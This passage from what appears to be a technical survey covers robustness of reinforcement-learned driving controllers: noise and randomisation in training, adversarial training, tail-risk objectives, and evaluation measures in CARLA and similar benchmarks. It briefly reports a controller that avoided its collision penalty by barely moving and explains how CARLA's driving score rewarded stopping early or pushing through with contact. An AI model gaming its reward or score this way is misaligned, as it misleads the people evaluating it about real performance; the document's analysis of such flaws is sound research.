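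To debug a failure, developers may need only the decision that led to it. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracts such decisions from unreliable tests of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo's modules exchange messages, and one of them plans the car's path. This planner gives the same output for the same input, but in a live run, small timing changes affect which messages have reached it when it starts planning.

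Huai and colleagues record the messages sent between modules during a run and afterwards reconstruct which ones the planner used for each path. They then give those messages to the planner again and compare the new path with the original. They do not record inside the planner because that would have added 50 milliseconds to a planning time of about 220, enough to disturb the timing further.

Of 6,158 generated scenarios, 658 ended in a collision in the first run. Only 471 of these collisions (72%) happened again in all nine reruns. The extracted tests reproduced the faulty plan behind all 658. They also matched 97% of planned paths exactly, while full reruns matched about 0.5% on average. Reproducing a failure with the extracted tests took 44 to 78% less time than with full reruns, depending on which program had generated the scenarios. The method also worked in a smaller check on Autoware,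 another open-source driving system.

The extracted test lets developers study a rare failure, but it doesn't make the full simulation any less nondeterministic or measure how often the failure occurs. It also can't confirm a repair by itself, because it stops failing once the planner no longer produces the old faulty path, even if the new path would lead to another collision. The developer still has to test the changed planner in closed loop.

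The approach should extend from Apollo's planner, which is not an end-to-end learned controller, to one trained by reinforcement learning. If the network returns the same action for the same observation, a developer can save the observations and replay the decision. The developer also needs to save the internal state of a controller with memory, and the state of the random number generator if the controller samples its actions.

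## Training methods meant to make controllers less sensitive

A repeatable simulator makes bad decisions easier to reproduce but doesn't prevent them, so developers have to change the training to make a controller less sensitive. They can disturb what the controller observes, vary the simulator, train the controller against an opponent, or change the quantity it maximises. The drawbacks of these methods often appear only in tests without disturbances, so the most useful comparisons report results with and without noise.

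### Noise added during training

The simplest method adds a fresh random error to the observation, the action or both at every training step:

```
maximise E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + ...]   with   a_t = π(o_t + n_t) + m_t
```

Here n_t and m_t are the random errors. The reward still depends on what the car actually does, so a controller that follows every false reading receives less reward. Errors in the action discourage the controller from relying on the car's exact response.

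The earlier lane-keeping formula shows the benefit and the drawback of making a controller less sensitive. Suppose a side wind pushes the car 1 centimetre per step and training minimises the average squared distance from the lane centre. The best fraction k to correct at each step is about 0.3 if the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and about 0.11 if it is 50 centimetres. The controller with k = 0.11 does better when measurements are poor, but with perfect measurements the wind holds it 9 centimetres off centre, compared with 3 for the controller with k = 0.3.

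An early success was *Simulation to Scaled City* (Jang, Remer and colleagues, 2018), which used reinforcement learning to train two automated cars, each leading a group of ordinary ones into a roundabout. The researchers trained one controller without noise and another with Gaussian noise on its observations and accelerations. The two reached almost the same reward in simulation. On model cars in a 1:25 scale city, the controller trained without noise sometimes caused collisions and pile-ups, while the one trained with noise drove without incident. Average travel time was 14.81 seconds with the noise-trained controller, 15.68 with the noise-free one and 15.71 when the Intelligent Driver Model drove every car.

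These averages come from three trials per learned controller and one trial of the baseline. Jang and colleagues caution that the tests were mostly deterministic, because the cars always lined up the same way.

A second study in the same city, *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues, 2019), weakens the conclusion. It varied the size of the groups and released them with random delays. It also compared Gaussian noise with errors from an adversary, a second learned program that chose them to lower the cars' reward.

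| Disturbance in training | Trials | Travel time against the baseline | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 3.5% shorter | 0 |
| Gaussian, observations | 18 | 2.6% shorter | 0 |
| Gaussian, actions | 37 | 2.4% shorter | 0 |
| Gaussian, both | 26 | 9.2% longer | 0 |
| Adversary, observations | 26 | 9.6% shorter | 10 |
| Adversary, actions | 23 | 6.4% shorter | 0 |
| Adversary, both | 29 | 6.3% shorter | 0 |

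This time the controller trained without noise transferred without a crash. The second study used a different learning algorithm and penalised jerky driving, either of which may have helped. Chalaki and colleagues conclude that controllers trained against an adversary transfer considerably better than those trained with Gaussian noise, but the two disturbances differed in size. The Gaussian error in the acceleration had a standard deviation of 0.5, while the adversary could change the acceleration by at most 0.1.

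Noise in training can even do harm. Santara, Rudra and colleagues (2020), in *MADRaS*, a simulator built on a car-racing game, trained six PPO controllers on one track. They then tested all six with observation noise and strong action noise (σ = 0.5, on a scale where commands run from −1 to 1):

| Noise in training | Average share of the lap completed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.38 |
| Observations only | 0.19 |
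| Actions only, σ = 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Actions only, σ = 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Observations, and actions with σ = 0.1 | 0.63 |
| Observations, and actions with σ = 0.5 | 0.68 |

Santara and colleagues conclude that training with both kinds of noise works best. But strong action noise alone does about as well, and two of the noise-trained controllers do worse than the one trained without noise. Differences between training runs could explain part of this pattern. The comparison also has no test without noise, so it doesn't show whether training with noise made the best three controllers worse at driving without it.

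### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's own settings, such as the car's mass, the grip of the road or the delay of the brakes. Before each episode, the training program draws a set of settings ξ from a distribution ρ. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the objective as an average over this family of simulators:

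```
maximise over π:   E over ξ from ρ of ( E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + ...] in simulator ξ )
```

The method protects against differences between the nominal model and the actual car or road, such as the hidden actuator factors in the work of Sisask and colleagues.

How cautious the trained controller is depends on ρ. A car can take a bend with a radius of 20 metres at 13.3 m/s if the friction coefficient is 0.9, but only at 9.9 m/s if the road is slippery and the coefficient is 0.5. Suppose the controller cannot observe the grip, and that it scores 1 point for getting round at the higher speed, 0.74 for getting round at the lower speed, and −C for sliding off the road. If 1% of training episodes are slippery, always driving at the higher speed scores 0.99 − 0.01C on average, which is more than 0.74 as long as C is below 25. If half the episodes are slippery, the lower speed scores more on average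 for any penalty C, and the controller learns to take the bend a quarter slower than necessary when the road is dry.

Racing experiments show a similar trade-off. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) trained PPO controllers for a one-eighth-scale car and multiplied its simulated parameters by random factors with a spread of up to 10%. As they varied friction more widely, lap times tended to rise, but the car strayed less beyond the edge of the track. When they varied all the parameters, including mass and weight distribution, the car was slower and left the track more than when they varied only friction.

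Czechmanowski and colleagues attribute the caution to their network's lack of memory. The network receives no history it could use to identify the version of the car it is driving, so it needs one driving style that suits every version. A controller with memory could adapt based on how the car responded to the last few commands. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) describes this approach, in which a network estimates the hidden settings from past observations.

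Randomisation can help on average but hurt in a particular case. Santara and colleagues trained one controller on a saloon-like stock car and another on a mixture of that car and a light buggy. On five unfamiliar cars, the controller trained on the mixture covered 48% of the track on average, compared with 30% for the one trained only on the stock car. On one of the five, though, the controller trained on the mixture covered only 30%, compared with 77% for the other.

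### Random noise and the worst case

Adversarial training replaces the average over random errors with the most harmful errors of a limited size:

```
maximise over π the minimum over δ_0, δ_1, ... of E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + ...]
with a_t = π(o_t + δ_t) and no element of δ_t larger than ε
```

Nobody can compute this minimum exactly for a neural network driving in traffic, so a learned adversary is used to approximate it. In a zero-sum game, such as the one in the second model-city study, the adversary's reward is the negative of the driver's reward. The two train at the same time, each against the current version of the other.

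An adversary can also control another car, for example one that cuts in. The car's movements stay physically possible, but the scene has to contain a suitable car. *V-Max* (2025), a training framework for driving controllers, shows its controller, trained with reinforcement learning, facing such a car and notes that the method used to generate the adversarial car doesn't apply in most scenarios.

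Worst-case errors can change an action much more than random errors of the same size. Suppose an action depends on 20 observed numbers and changes by w for each unit of change in any of them. If an attack moves all 20 by 0.05 in the harmful direction, the action changes by 20 × 0.05w = w. If each number instead moves by 0.05 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the typical effect is √20 × 0.05w, or 0.22w. All 20 random changes are in the harmful direction only about once in a million draws. An adversary can also wait until the decision is close and then push in the same direction for several steps, while independent errors often change direction between steps.

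A controller can therefore pass many random tests and still fail against an attack. A controller trained against an adversary can also fail under random noise, even when every error is within the adversary's limit ε, because the adversary finds only some of the harmful errors and the controller learns to resist those. Gaussian noise also has no upper limit. With σ = 0.05, about a third of individual errors exceed 0.05 in size, so almost every observation of 20 numbers contains at least one error larger than an adversary with ε = 0.05 could use.

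The ten crashes in the second model-city study suggest that adversarial training can still leave a controller unsafe in practice. The controller trained against an adversary that altered its observations accelerated especially fast, and its two automated cars repeatedly collided with each other under ordinary disturbances.

### Penalties on changes of action

A more direct approach penalises the controller for acting differently on two nearby observations:

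```
maximise E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + ...] − λ·E[(π(o) − π(o + δ))²]
```

The weight λ sets how much reward training may give up for steadier actions. The error δ can be random or adversarial, and the controller becomes steadier mainly against the kind used in training.

The penalty does the most harm where a small change in the observation should change the action. In the left turn, a controller might brake at 2 m/s² when the gap is 4.9 seconds and accelerate at 2 m/s² when it is 5.1. If the penalty allows the command to change by only 4 m/s² per second of gap, the transition from braking to accelerating stretches over gaps from 4.5 to 5.5 seconds. The car then accelerates gently at gaps that are barely large enough, and creeping into a junction can be worse than waiting or going. A steady action can also be wrong, as the TD3 controller's collisions showed.

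In *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision*, Xia, Liang and colleagues (2025) add a regularisation term that prevents large changes to their reinforcement-learned controller in a training update, because the controller has to act on imperfect perception. Such a term can steady training, but it does not directly limit how strongly the finished controller reacts to a false measurement.

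### IGCARL

Fan and colleagues combine an adversary with two constraints in a method called IGCARL, short for intelligent general-sum constrained adversarial reinforcement learning. They published it in October 2025 and tested it on the unprotected left turn, with the observations and reward described in the first section. Each training step has four stages:

1. The adversary receives the true observation o and outputs a target acceleration.
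2. An attack program alters the observation in 50 small steps to move the driver's action towards that target, without changing any element by more than ε.
3. The driver acts on the altered observation o′.
4. The driver receives its usual reward for driving fast without colliding, while the adversary receives 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

"General-sum" means the adversary's reward and the car's reward need not add up to zero. A zero-sum adversary could earn reward by making the car drive slowly, but this one is rewarded only for collisions. It is trained by reinforcement learning, so it can learn a series of small errors that leads to a collision several steps later.

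The driver maximises its reward under two constraints:

```
C1:  E[Q_adv(o, π(o))] ≤ 0.01
C2:  E[(π(o) − π(o′))²] ≤ 0.01
```

Q_adv is the adversary's estimate of the collision reward that will follow an action. C1 makes the driver choose actions with a low Q_adv when its observations are correct, so that training under attack doesn't spoil its normal driving. C2 keeps the driver's actions under attack close to those it would take without one. Each constraint has a weight, like λ above, that rises while the driver violates the constraint and falls towards zero while it complies.

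The comparison includes three standard algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3), two methods designed for safety but not against attacks (SAC_Lag and FNI) and an earlier adversarial method, DARRL. The table gives the percentage of left turns completed without a collision, measured over 200 episodes:

| Controller | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 41.3 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
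| SAC | 100 | 99.2 | 35.4 | 6.5 |
| TD3 | 74.4 | 57.0 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| SAC_Lag | 100 | 98.5 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| FNI | 100 | 90.4 | 50.3 | 7.0 |
| DARRL | 98.5 | 97.4 | 57.3 | 68.2 |
| IGCARL | 100 | 96.0 | 74.5 | 87.2 |

PPO, SAC, SAC_Lag and FNI complete every turn when there is no attack and almost none under the strongest one, so success in clean conditions is a poor guide to resistance to attack. IGCARL has a large lead under strong attacks. The improvement of "at least 27.9%" that Fan and colleagues report is relative to DARRL's 68.2%, so it amounts to 19 percentage points. It doesn't hold at ε = 0.01, where SAC, SAC_Lag and DARRL all do slightly better than IGCARL.

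Both adversarially trained controllers do better at ε = 0.05 than at 0.03. A fixed controller cannot do better against the worst-case attack at the larger limit, because that limit allows every attack the smaller one does. Either a separate controller was trained for each attack size, or the adversary at 0.05 missed more damaging attacks that were available. The test also uses the kind of adversary that IGCARL trained against, which gives IGCARL an advantage over DARRL.

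IGCARL gives up a little speed in clean conditions. According to the results table, it averages 12.57 m/s, 4% less than SAC_Lag, but the paper's text gives the difference as 2.5%.

Fan and colleagues tested random noise by drawing perturbed observations from a sphere of radius 0.05. IGCARL's actions changed by no more than 0.15, while DARRL's sometimes changed by more than 0.2. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that DARRL's resistance to attacks doesn't carry over well to random noise. The difference is in the expected direction, but its size is hard to judge because they give no unit. If 1 stands for full acceleration, 0.15 is 1.1 m/s², which a passenger would notice. If the figures are in m/s², both changes are negligible.

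The random-noise test is also much milder than the attack of the same nominal size, 0.05. If the radius refers to ordinary distance, the errors in all 20 or so observed values have a combined length of 0.05, so a typical single error is about 0.01, whereas the attack can change every value by 0.05. In the equal-weights example above, the attack's effect would be 20 times that of a typical random draw. Fan and colleagues measured only the change in action in this test, so whether random noise of this size causes collisions is still unknown.

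### The bad tail of the return

Ordinary reinforcement learning compares actions by their average return, which can be high even when an action occasionally ends in disaster. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) instead trains a network to predict the whole distribution of returns for each action.

The network learns quantiles of the return, such as the value that the worst 10% of outcomes fall below. For this quantile, training penalizes an estimate that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, so the estimate settles where about one outcome in ten falls below it. The controller can then choose the action with the best conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

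In the example of the bend with 1% slippery episodes, the worst tenth of the fast runs contains all the crashes and nine times as many successes. Its average is 0.9 − 0.1C. The choice of objective then changes how costly a crash has to be before the controller slows down:

| Objective | The lower speed wins if a crash costs |
|---|---|
| Average return | more than 25 points |
| CVaR with α = 0.1 | more than 1.6 points |
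| Worst case | anything at all |

Tail-risk training thus lies between domain randomisation and the max-min problem, and α sets how close it is to each. Hoel and colleagues found that it let their controller trade risk against travel time at simulated junctions with a blocked view. It protects only against uncertainty that the training simulator contains. If no simulated driver runs a red light, for example, the learned tail will include no crashes of that kind, even with a smaller α.

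### Ensembles and a safe fallback

An ensemble addresses that gap by detecting situations that training did not cover. Hoel and colleagues train several networks on different samples of the same experience. Each network k estimates the value of an action as

```
Q_k = f_k + β·p_k
```

where training adjusts f_k, while p_k is a random network that stays fixed. In familiar situations the data pull all the sums towards the same value. In unfamiliar ones nothing corrects the random parts, so the networks disagree. If the variance of their estimates exceeds a threshold, the car switches to a predefined fallback. The full method gives each member a distribution of returns as well, and also hands over when the predicted outcome is too uncertain. In the simulated tests, the disagreement identified situations outside the training distribution, such as a speeding driver.

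An ensemble can catch sensor faults that produce strange inputs, but it cannot recognise observation noise that produces plausible false ones. If the controller receives a distance of 80 metres when the true distance is 75, the input looks like any other car at 80 metres, and all the networks can agree on the wrong action. The same happens when a truck hides the oncoming car.

Handing over control must also leave the car safe. Braking usually does this at the stop line but may not halfway across the oncoming lane. Hoel (2021), in *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning*, assumes that a separate safety layer always monitors the learned decisions. He tested the methods only in simulation and leaves open whether a learned method can guarantee safety.

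A program can also check each action by simulating a few steps ahead. *REINS* (2026) reports highway tests of a planner built around such checks. With Gaussian noise at 10% of each variable's normal spread, the planner's collision rate rises from 5.67% to 8.14%, while a competing planner, Plan-R1, goes from 12.83% to 19.87%. These are relative increases of 44% and 55%, so the planner is somewhat less sensitive to noise, but its main advantage is a lower collision rate without noise. A controller trained by reinforcement learning could use the same kind of check, although the check would rely on the same false measurements as the controller.

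### Whether randomisation makes driving too cautious

The racing laps support this objection, and so does the 9.2% longer travel time with Gaussian noise on both observations and actions in the model city. Xia and colleagues find that their robust controller drives more conservatively, and they count its lower energy use as a benefit. Badly chosen noise can add to the problem. In the first model-city study, using the same σ for all inputs led to errors of 1.5 m/s in speed but 44 metres in the distance to the car ahead. Jang and colleagues observe that such uncertainty produces a cautious controller.

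Results from robots suggest that training with randomisation doesn't always make a controller cautious. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) tested a walking humanoid under normal conditions and found that the error in forward speed was smallest with a medium range of randomisation (0.20 m/s, against 0.27 with a wide range and 0.35 with a narrow one). *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that a controller trained without randomisation was slightly slower in simulation, even when the test had no noise, and fell at once on the real robot. Neither machine is a car, but both controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, and comparing them with the racing results suggests that randomisation can reduce performance when it is excessive but not necessarily when it is moderate.

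Testing only in simulation may also exaggerate how much these methods reduce performance. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) trained a car to slide around a figure of eight. In 100 simulated trials per controller, the one trained without random disturbances succeeded 80% of the time and the one trained with full randomisation 75%. The difference could easily be due to chance, but a developer choosing by success rate would have picked the wrong controller, because only the fully randomised one worked on the real car.

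*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important properties of the real machine first and randomising only what remains uncertain. For the bend, that could mean a narrower range of grip and a smaller loss of speed on dry roads.

### Whether robustness ends at the trained range

For observation noise, the objection has some support. Sabaa and Emam's path-following controller kept most of its accuracy at the noise level it was trained on, but not at two and a half times that level. In the *MADRaS* tests, training with only weak action noise gave no protection against strong action noise. Fan and colleagues' method also kept its lead over DARRL at two other traffic densities, but the stated densities, 0.03 and 0.07, are far below the 0.5 used in training. Unless those figures are misprints, the controller was never tested in denser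 traffic than it had trained in.

Other disturbances give a more favourable picture of reinforcement learning. *V-Max* compares three controllers on 294 recorded scenarios, with normal and with disturbed starting states:

| Controller | Collisions, normal start | Collisions, disturbed start |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (SAC) | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Imitation | 8.9% | 32.8% |
| Hand-written (PDM) | 4.4% | 5.5% |

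The reinforcement-learned controller still has the fewest collisions, though its rate nearly doubles, from about five scenarios to nine. *Shift & Drift* (2026) finds a similar contrast when it adds actuator noise in nuPlan. CaRL, the reinforcement-learned controller, keeps every score above 85. Controllers trained by imitation lose up to 20 or 30 points at high noise, even though their training included recovering from disturbed states. Two of them, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, lose about 10 points more when the noise persists from step to step, which is consistent with the earlier calculation for lane keeping.

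Learning from its own mistakes may therefore give a controller some robustness without explicit training for it. But both comparisons disturb the car's position or motion and leave its observations correct. A controller that can correct a real displacement may still respond badly when an observation error makes the car appear displaced.

According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, randomisation should help when the real system falls within or near the variations used in training. It recommends testing in nominal conditions and with settings, sensor conditions and delays that were not used in training. For a controller trained with independent Gaussian noise, one such test could keep the same σ but make each error last for a second. Another could remove the oncoming car from the observation for half a second.

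## What to measure: changed decisions, changed outcomes and failure boundaries

Robustness studies report different measures, such as the change in acceleration, the share of a lap completed and the collision rate. A controller can do well on one measure and badly on another, so a tester has to choose the measures before comparing controllers or training methods.

### Three levels of measure

A disturbance can change the controller's output, the manoeuvre it chooses, or the way the run ends. Let o be the undisturbed observation in some state and o′ the disturbed observation in the same state. Then:

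```
action change:    A  = average of |π(o′) − π(o)|
flip rate:        F  = share of decision points at which m(o′) ≠ m(o)
outcome change:   ΔY = Y(disturbed runs) − Y(undisturbed runs)
```

Here m is a rule that maps an action to a manoeuvre, for instance "go" if the car at the stop line accelerates. Y summarises complete runs, so measuring it requires closed-loop tests.

The first two measures compare outputs in the same state. If a tester instead compares actions from two runs after five seconds, the cars may already be in different places, so any difference between their actions no longer shows how the controller reacts to noise. For a controller that samples its actions, the tester should compare action probabilities, because two samples can differ even when the observation is the same.

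The flip rate depends on what counts as a decision point. Suppose a run has 200 steps, the car spends 10 of them at the stop line, and noise flips the decision at only 2 steps, both at the stop line. The flip rate is 20% at the stop line but 1% over the whole run. Testers should also count flips from "wait" to "go" separately, because they are usually more dangerous than flips from "go" to "wait".

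Three useful choices of Y for outcomes are the collision rate, the minimum distance to other road users and the average over the worst runs. Suppose the ego vehicle passes a cyclist at 2.0 metres in each of ten undisturbed runs. With noise, it passes at 2.2 metres in nine runs and at 0.2 metres in the tenth. The collision rate stays at zero and the average distance stays at 2.0 metres, but the average over the worst tenth of runs falls from 2.0 to 0.2 metres.

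A low collision rate may only mean that the car hardly moves. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learned controller, TIRL-SAC, that had a fairly low collision rate of 0.083 during training but an extremely high number of collisions per kilometre. It had learned to avoid the collision penalty by staying almost stationary. A tester therefore needs to measure progress as well as the collision rate.

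### When actions and outcomes disagree

Actions can change a great deal without affecting the outcome. In one *Fail2Drive* scenario, Gerstenecker and colleagues place a mailbox on the centre line, where it does not block the ego vehicle's path. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives the exact positions of all objects, swerves widely around it. Across the scenarios with such irrelevant objects, its scores stay high, though it drives about 10% slower. The swerve still matters because it could cause a collision if there were a car in the next lane.

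The racing controller of Leng and colleagues, which slowed down under noise without more sideslip violations, is a milder example from reinforcement learning.

The reverse case, in which actions barely change but the outcome does, is more dangerous. Fan and colleagues tested a TD3 controller that changed its action very little under small errors but failed almost every left turn under attack. In another test, they attacked several controllers in a single episode. Two of them, FNI and DARRL, hardly changed their actions before entering the junction but collided while crossing it. Fan and colleagues think that small shifts accumulated over several steps.

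Such accumulation does not require a large error at any step. If a car takes 4 seconds to clear the lane while accelerating at 2 m/s², accelerating 0.2 m/s² less throughout the crossing adds about 0.2 seconds. The car still clears the lane in time if the margin is one second, but it collides if the margin is 0.1 seconds. Action change therefore helps explain why an outcome changed, but it cannot replace the outcome as a measure of safety.

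### Degradation curves

A degradation curve plots an outcome against the size of the disturbance. It requires the same scenarios at every noise level, including a test without noise. The *REINS* planner and its competitor Plan-R1 give a gradual curve on a simulated highway:

| Disturbance | Collisions, *REINS* | Collisions, Plan-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67% | 12.83% |
| 2.5% noise | 5.92% | 13.71% |
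| 5% noise | 6.51% | 15.42% |
| 10% noise | 8.14% | 19.87% |
| 5% of frames missing | 6.88% | 16.50% |

Each doubling of the noise roughly triples the number of additional collisions. A tester who measured only the lowest noise level and assumed a straight line would predict an increase of 3.5 percentage points for Plan-R1 at 10% noise, half the actual increase of 7.0. The last row needs a separate curve because missing frames and Gaussian noise have no common scale.

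Other curves drop sharply. Sabaa and Emam's path-following controller, for example, lost its accuracy between noise levels of 0.02 and 0.05. Testing at only one of those levels would have made the controller look either robust or useless. Testers should therefore start with widely spaced levels and add more wherever the outcome changes quickly.

An average reward can hide a near-total failure. At each step, the left-turn controllers of Fan and colleagues receive a reward equal to their speed divided by 15 m/s, and they lose 1 point for a collision. Under the strongest attack, PPO's success rate falls from 100% to 1%, but its average speed rises from 13.05 to 13.67 m/s. Over 20 steps, the extra speed adds 0.8 points, which nearly offsets the penalty, so the average reward would fall by only about 1% if a collision did not end the run early.

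Different outcomes can also respond differently as noise increases. *CoPark* (2026) trains a parking controller by self-play without noise, then adds Gaussian errors to the positions and headings of other vehicles. The success rate is 84.7% without noise and falls by 1.2, 3.5 and 9.1 percentage points at three increasing noise levels. Collisions with other vehicles rise from 2.4% to 5.6%, while collisions with fixed objects stay between 1.7% and 2.2%. This makes sense because the controller takes its sideways position from a plan based on the static map, which the noise does not affect. The increase in collisions accounts for less than half of the 9.1-point fall in success, so most of the additional failures must be runs in which the car did not finish parking.

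### How CARLA's driving score can reward contact

Many studies in CARLA combine progress and safety in one number, the driving score:

```
driving score = R · P
```

R is the percentage of the route completed, and P is a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the program multiplies P by 0.60 for each collision with a vehicle, 0.65 for a collision with a fixed object and 0.50 for a collision with a pedestrian. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces the multiplication with

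```
P = 1 / (1 + sum of c_j · n_j)
```

where n_j is the number of infractions of type j, and c_j is 0.70 for vehicles, 0.60 for fixed objects and 1.0 for pedestrians.

CARLA made this change in March 2025 because participants had found they could raise their scores by stopping early. Suppose a car hits another vehicle every 2 kilometres on a 10-kilometre route. Under the old formula, it scores 100 × 0.6⁵, or 7.8 points, if it finishes the route. Stopping after 3.9 kilometres would give it about 14 points, if the penalty is treated as continuous. Under the new formula, continuing to the end always raises the score in this example. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) had already shown the problem on official CARLA routes and proposed a normalised score, which *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses for long routes.

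Neither version solves the opposite problem. Suppose two parked cars block the road 40% of the way along a route, and ignore all other penalties:

| Behaviour | Score, version 2.0 | Score, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the blockage | 40 | 40 |
| Finishes after one contact | 60 | 59 |
| Finishes after two contacts | 36 | 42 |

Stopping is the correct behaviour, but in both versions a car that pushes through with one contact scores higher than one that stops. In the new version, this is true even with two contacts. Teams that select controllers by driving score may therefore prefer one that treats contact as acceptable.

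Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* that the score also ignores whether a collision was avoidable. They generate only tests that the ego vehicle can in principle handle safely. At a crossing, they first measure how long a particular controller takes to clear the conflict area on an empty road. If the left-turning car needs 4 seconds and the speed limit is 15 m/s, it can go safely when the oncoming car is at least 60 metres away. They then vary the oncoming car's distance around this critical value to find where the controller switches from waiting to going.

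A success rate is the share of scenarios completed correctly, so it doesn't trade progress against penalties. But a light scrape and a serious crash count the same, and a correct stop at a blocked road counts as a failure if success requires reaching the end of the route.

### Paired routes in Fail2Drive

To measure the effect of one change, Gerstenecker and colleagues test controllers on pairs of CARLA routes. Their benchmark has 200 routes, averaging 219 metres, in 100 pairs. One route in each pair contains a standard scenario, and the other keeps the road, starting positions and traffic settings but changes one feature, such as the appearance of an obstacle. *BLUE* (2026), which uses the benchmark, gives the relative change in a measure M as

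```
100 · (M_changed − M_standard) / M_standard
```

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned controllers, using three seeds, and found an average relative fall in success of 22.8%. The results in their table give an average absolute fall of 15 percentage points. The drop was largest for PlanT 2.0, from 85% to 58%. Their own rule-based driver fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, which is good evidence that most of the changed routes were still possible to complete.

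The pairs show which features the decisions depend on. At one construction site, PlanT 2.0's combined score (the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate) fell from 100 to 0 when the cones were missing, although the large warning sign remained and the controller received the exact position of every object. Altering the texture of stop signs had no effect on three of the four controllers that Gerstenecker and colleagues analysed in detail.

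Relative changes can favour weak controllers. TCP had the lowest driving score on standard routes, at 24.7, and lost only 0.8% of it on the changed routes. CARLA's nondeterminism also affects the comparison, because the two routes in a pair can end differently even if the changed feature has no effect. Averaging over 100 pairs and three seeds reduces this problem, but a single surprising pair should be rerun before anyone draws a conclusion from it.

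The 22.8% may not apply to reinforcement learning, because none of the seven controllers was chosen to represent it. The paired design works with any controller. Its main limitation is that it compares only two conditions, so it can show that behaviour changed but not at which value of a factor it changed.

### Commitment and competence

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, look for the failure boundary by varying one factor in small steps across a set of scenarios, which they call a family. In one CARLA family, two parked cars leave a corridor that narrows over twelve steps from 3.64 metres to zero. Each controller drives through the corridor at every width with three traffic seeds.

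For each value x of the factor, Bulat and colleagues estimate two probabilities:

```
commitment:   P_go(x)    = Pr(the controller attempts the passage)
competence:   P_clean(x) = Pr(it passes without contact)
```

If commitment is high and competence is low, the controller attempts something it cannot do. If both are low at a width a car can pass through, the controller is too cautious. The driving score does not distinguish between these two faults.

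To locate the boundary, they fit a logistic curve to the results. When a larger x makes the passage easier, the curve is

```
P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − x*)))
```

At x = x*, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so x* is the failure boundary. β sets the steepness of the curve. For example, with x* = 5 seconds and β = 4 per second, P is 12% at 4.5 seconds and 88% at 5.5 seconds. If all failures lie on one side and all successes on the other, many curves fit equally well, so Bulat and colleagues report the two neighbouring values between which the result changes. If the rate never crosses one half in the tested range, they report no boundary.

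CARLA's nondeterminism makes the position of the crossing point x* uncertain. When Bulat and colleagues ran one variant five times with the same seed, they got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. They therefore treat each run as an independent draw, pool the seeds at each width and use a bootstrap to calculate a 95% interval for x*. They resample the recorded runs at each width with replacement, refit the curve and repeat this many times. The interval comes from the spread of the resulting crossing points, so it is wider when runs at the same width have different outcomes.

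With only three runs per width, the bootstrap can miss much of this variation. A controller with a 70% chance of passing cleanly will do so in all three runs about a third of the time. When that happens, every resample also contains three successes, so the bootstrap shows no variation at all.

In the narrowing corridor, the learned controller TFv6 has a commitment boundary of 2.82 metres and a competence boundary of 2.84 metres, so it attempts almost exactly the widths it can handle. Two other learned controllers, BridgeDrive and SimLingo, attempt every width, including the closed road, but BridgeDrive passes cleanly only from 2.90 metres and SimLingo only from 3.38 metres. BridgeDrive pushes one of the parked cars up to 55 metres.

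A car can pass cleanly with very little clearance. In a second corridor family, TFv6, BridgeDrive and TF++ (TransFuser++) passed cleanly 42 times, but in 15 of those runs they cleared a barrier by less than the 13-centimetre allowance for the car's mirrors. Those runs scored between 86 and 97. Recording the minimum distance as well as the pass would have shown how small the margins were.

### Decision accuracy and the rarity of waiting

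Commitment and competence describe what a controller does. To judge whether it was right, Bulat and colleagues label each variant as one where the car should go or one where it should stop. They count a corridor as blocked below 2.30 metres, which is the car's width of 1.84 metres plus allowances for mirrors and clearance. Decision accuracy is then

```
DA = ½ · [ Pr(clean pass | should go) + Pr(stop | should stop) ]
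```

A controller that always stops scores 0.50, and one that always goes scores at most 0.50.

Two more families use a left turn with traffic lights across a single lane of oncoming cars. One varies the oncoming cars' speed and the other varies their spacing. Bulat and colleagues measure the gaps from the recorded traffic and label a gap usable if the turning car could cross from a standstill with half a second to spare. The table combines these two families with the first corridor. For PlanT 2.0, it shows the most accurate of three saved versions.

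| Controller | Driving score | Decision accuracy (95% interval) | Stops at blocked widths | Waits at short gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 79.8 | 0.74 (0.67–0.81) | 12 of 12 | 13 of 29 |
| TFv6 | 75.5 | 0.60 (0.53–0.68) | 12 of 12 | 6 of 29 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 72.6 | 0.56 (0.50–0.61) | 3 of 12 | 0 of 29 |
| TF++ | 59.5 | 0.49 (0.41–0.57) | 12 of 12 | 0 of 29 |
| HiP-AD | 70.4 | 0.44 (0.39–0.49) | 11 of 12 | 0 of 29 |
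| SimLingo | 63.0 | 0.28 (0.19–0.36) | 0 of 12 | 0 of 29 |
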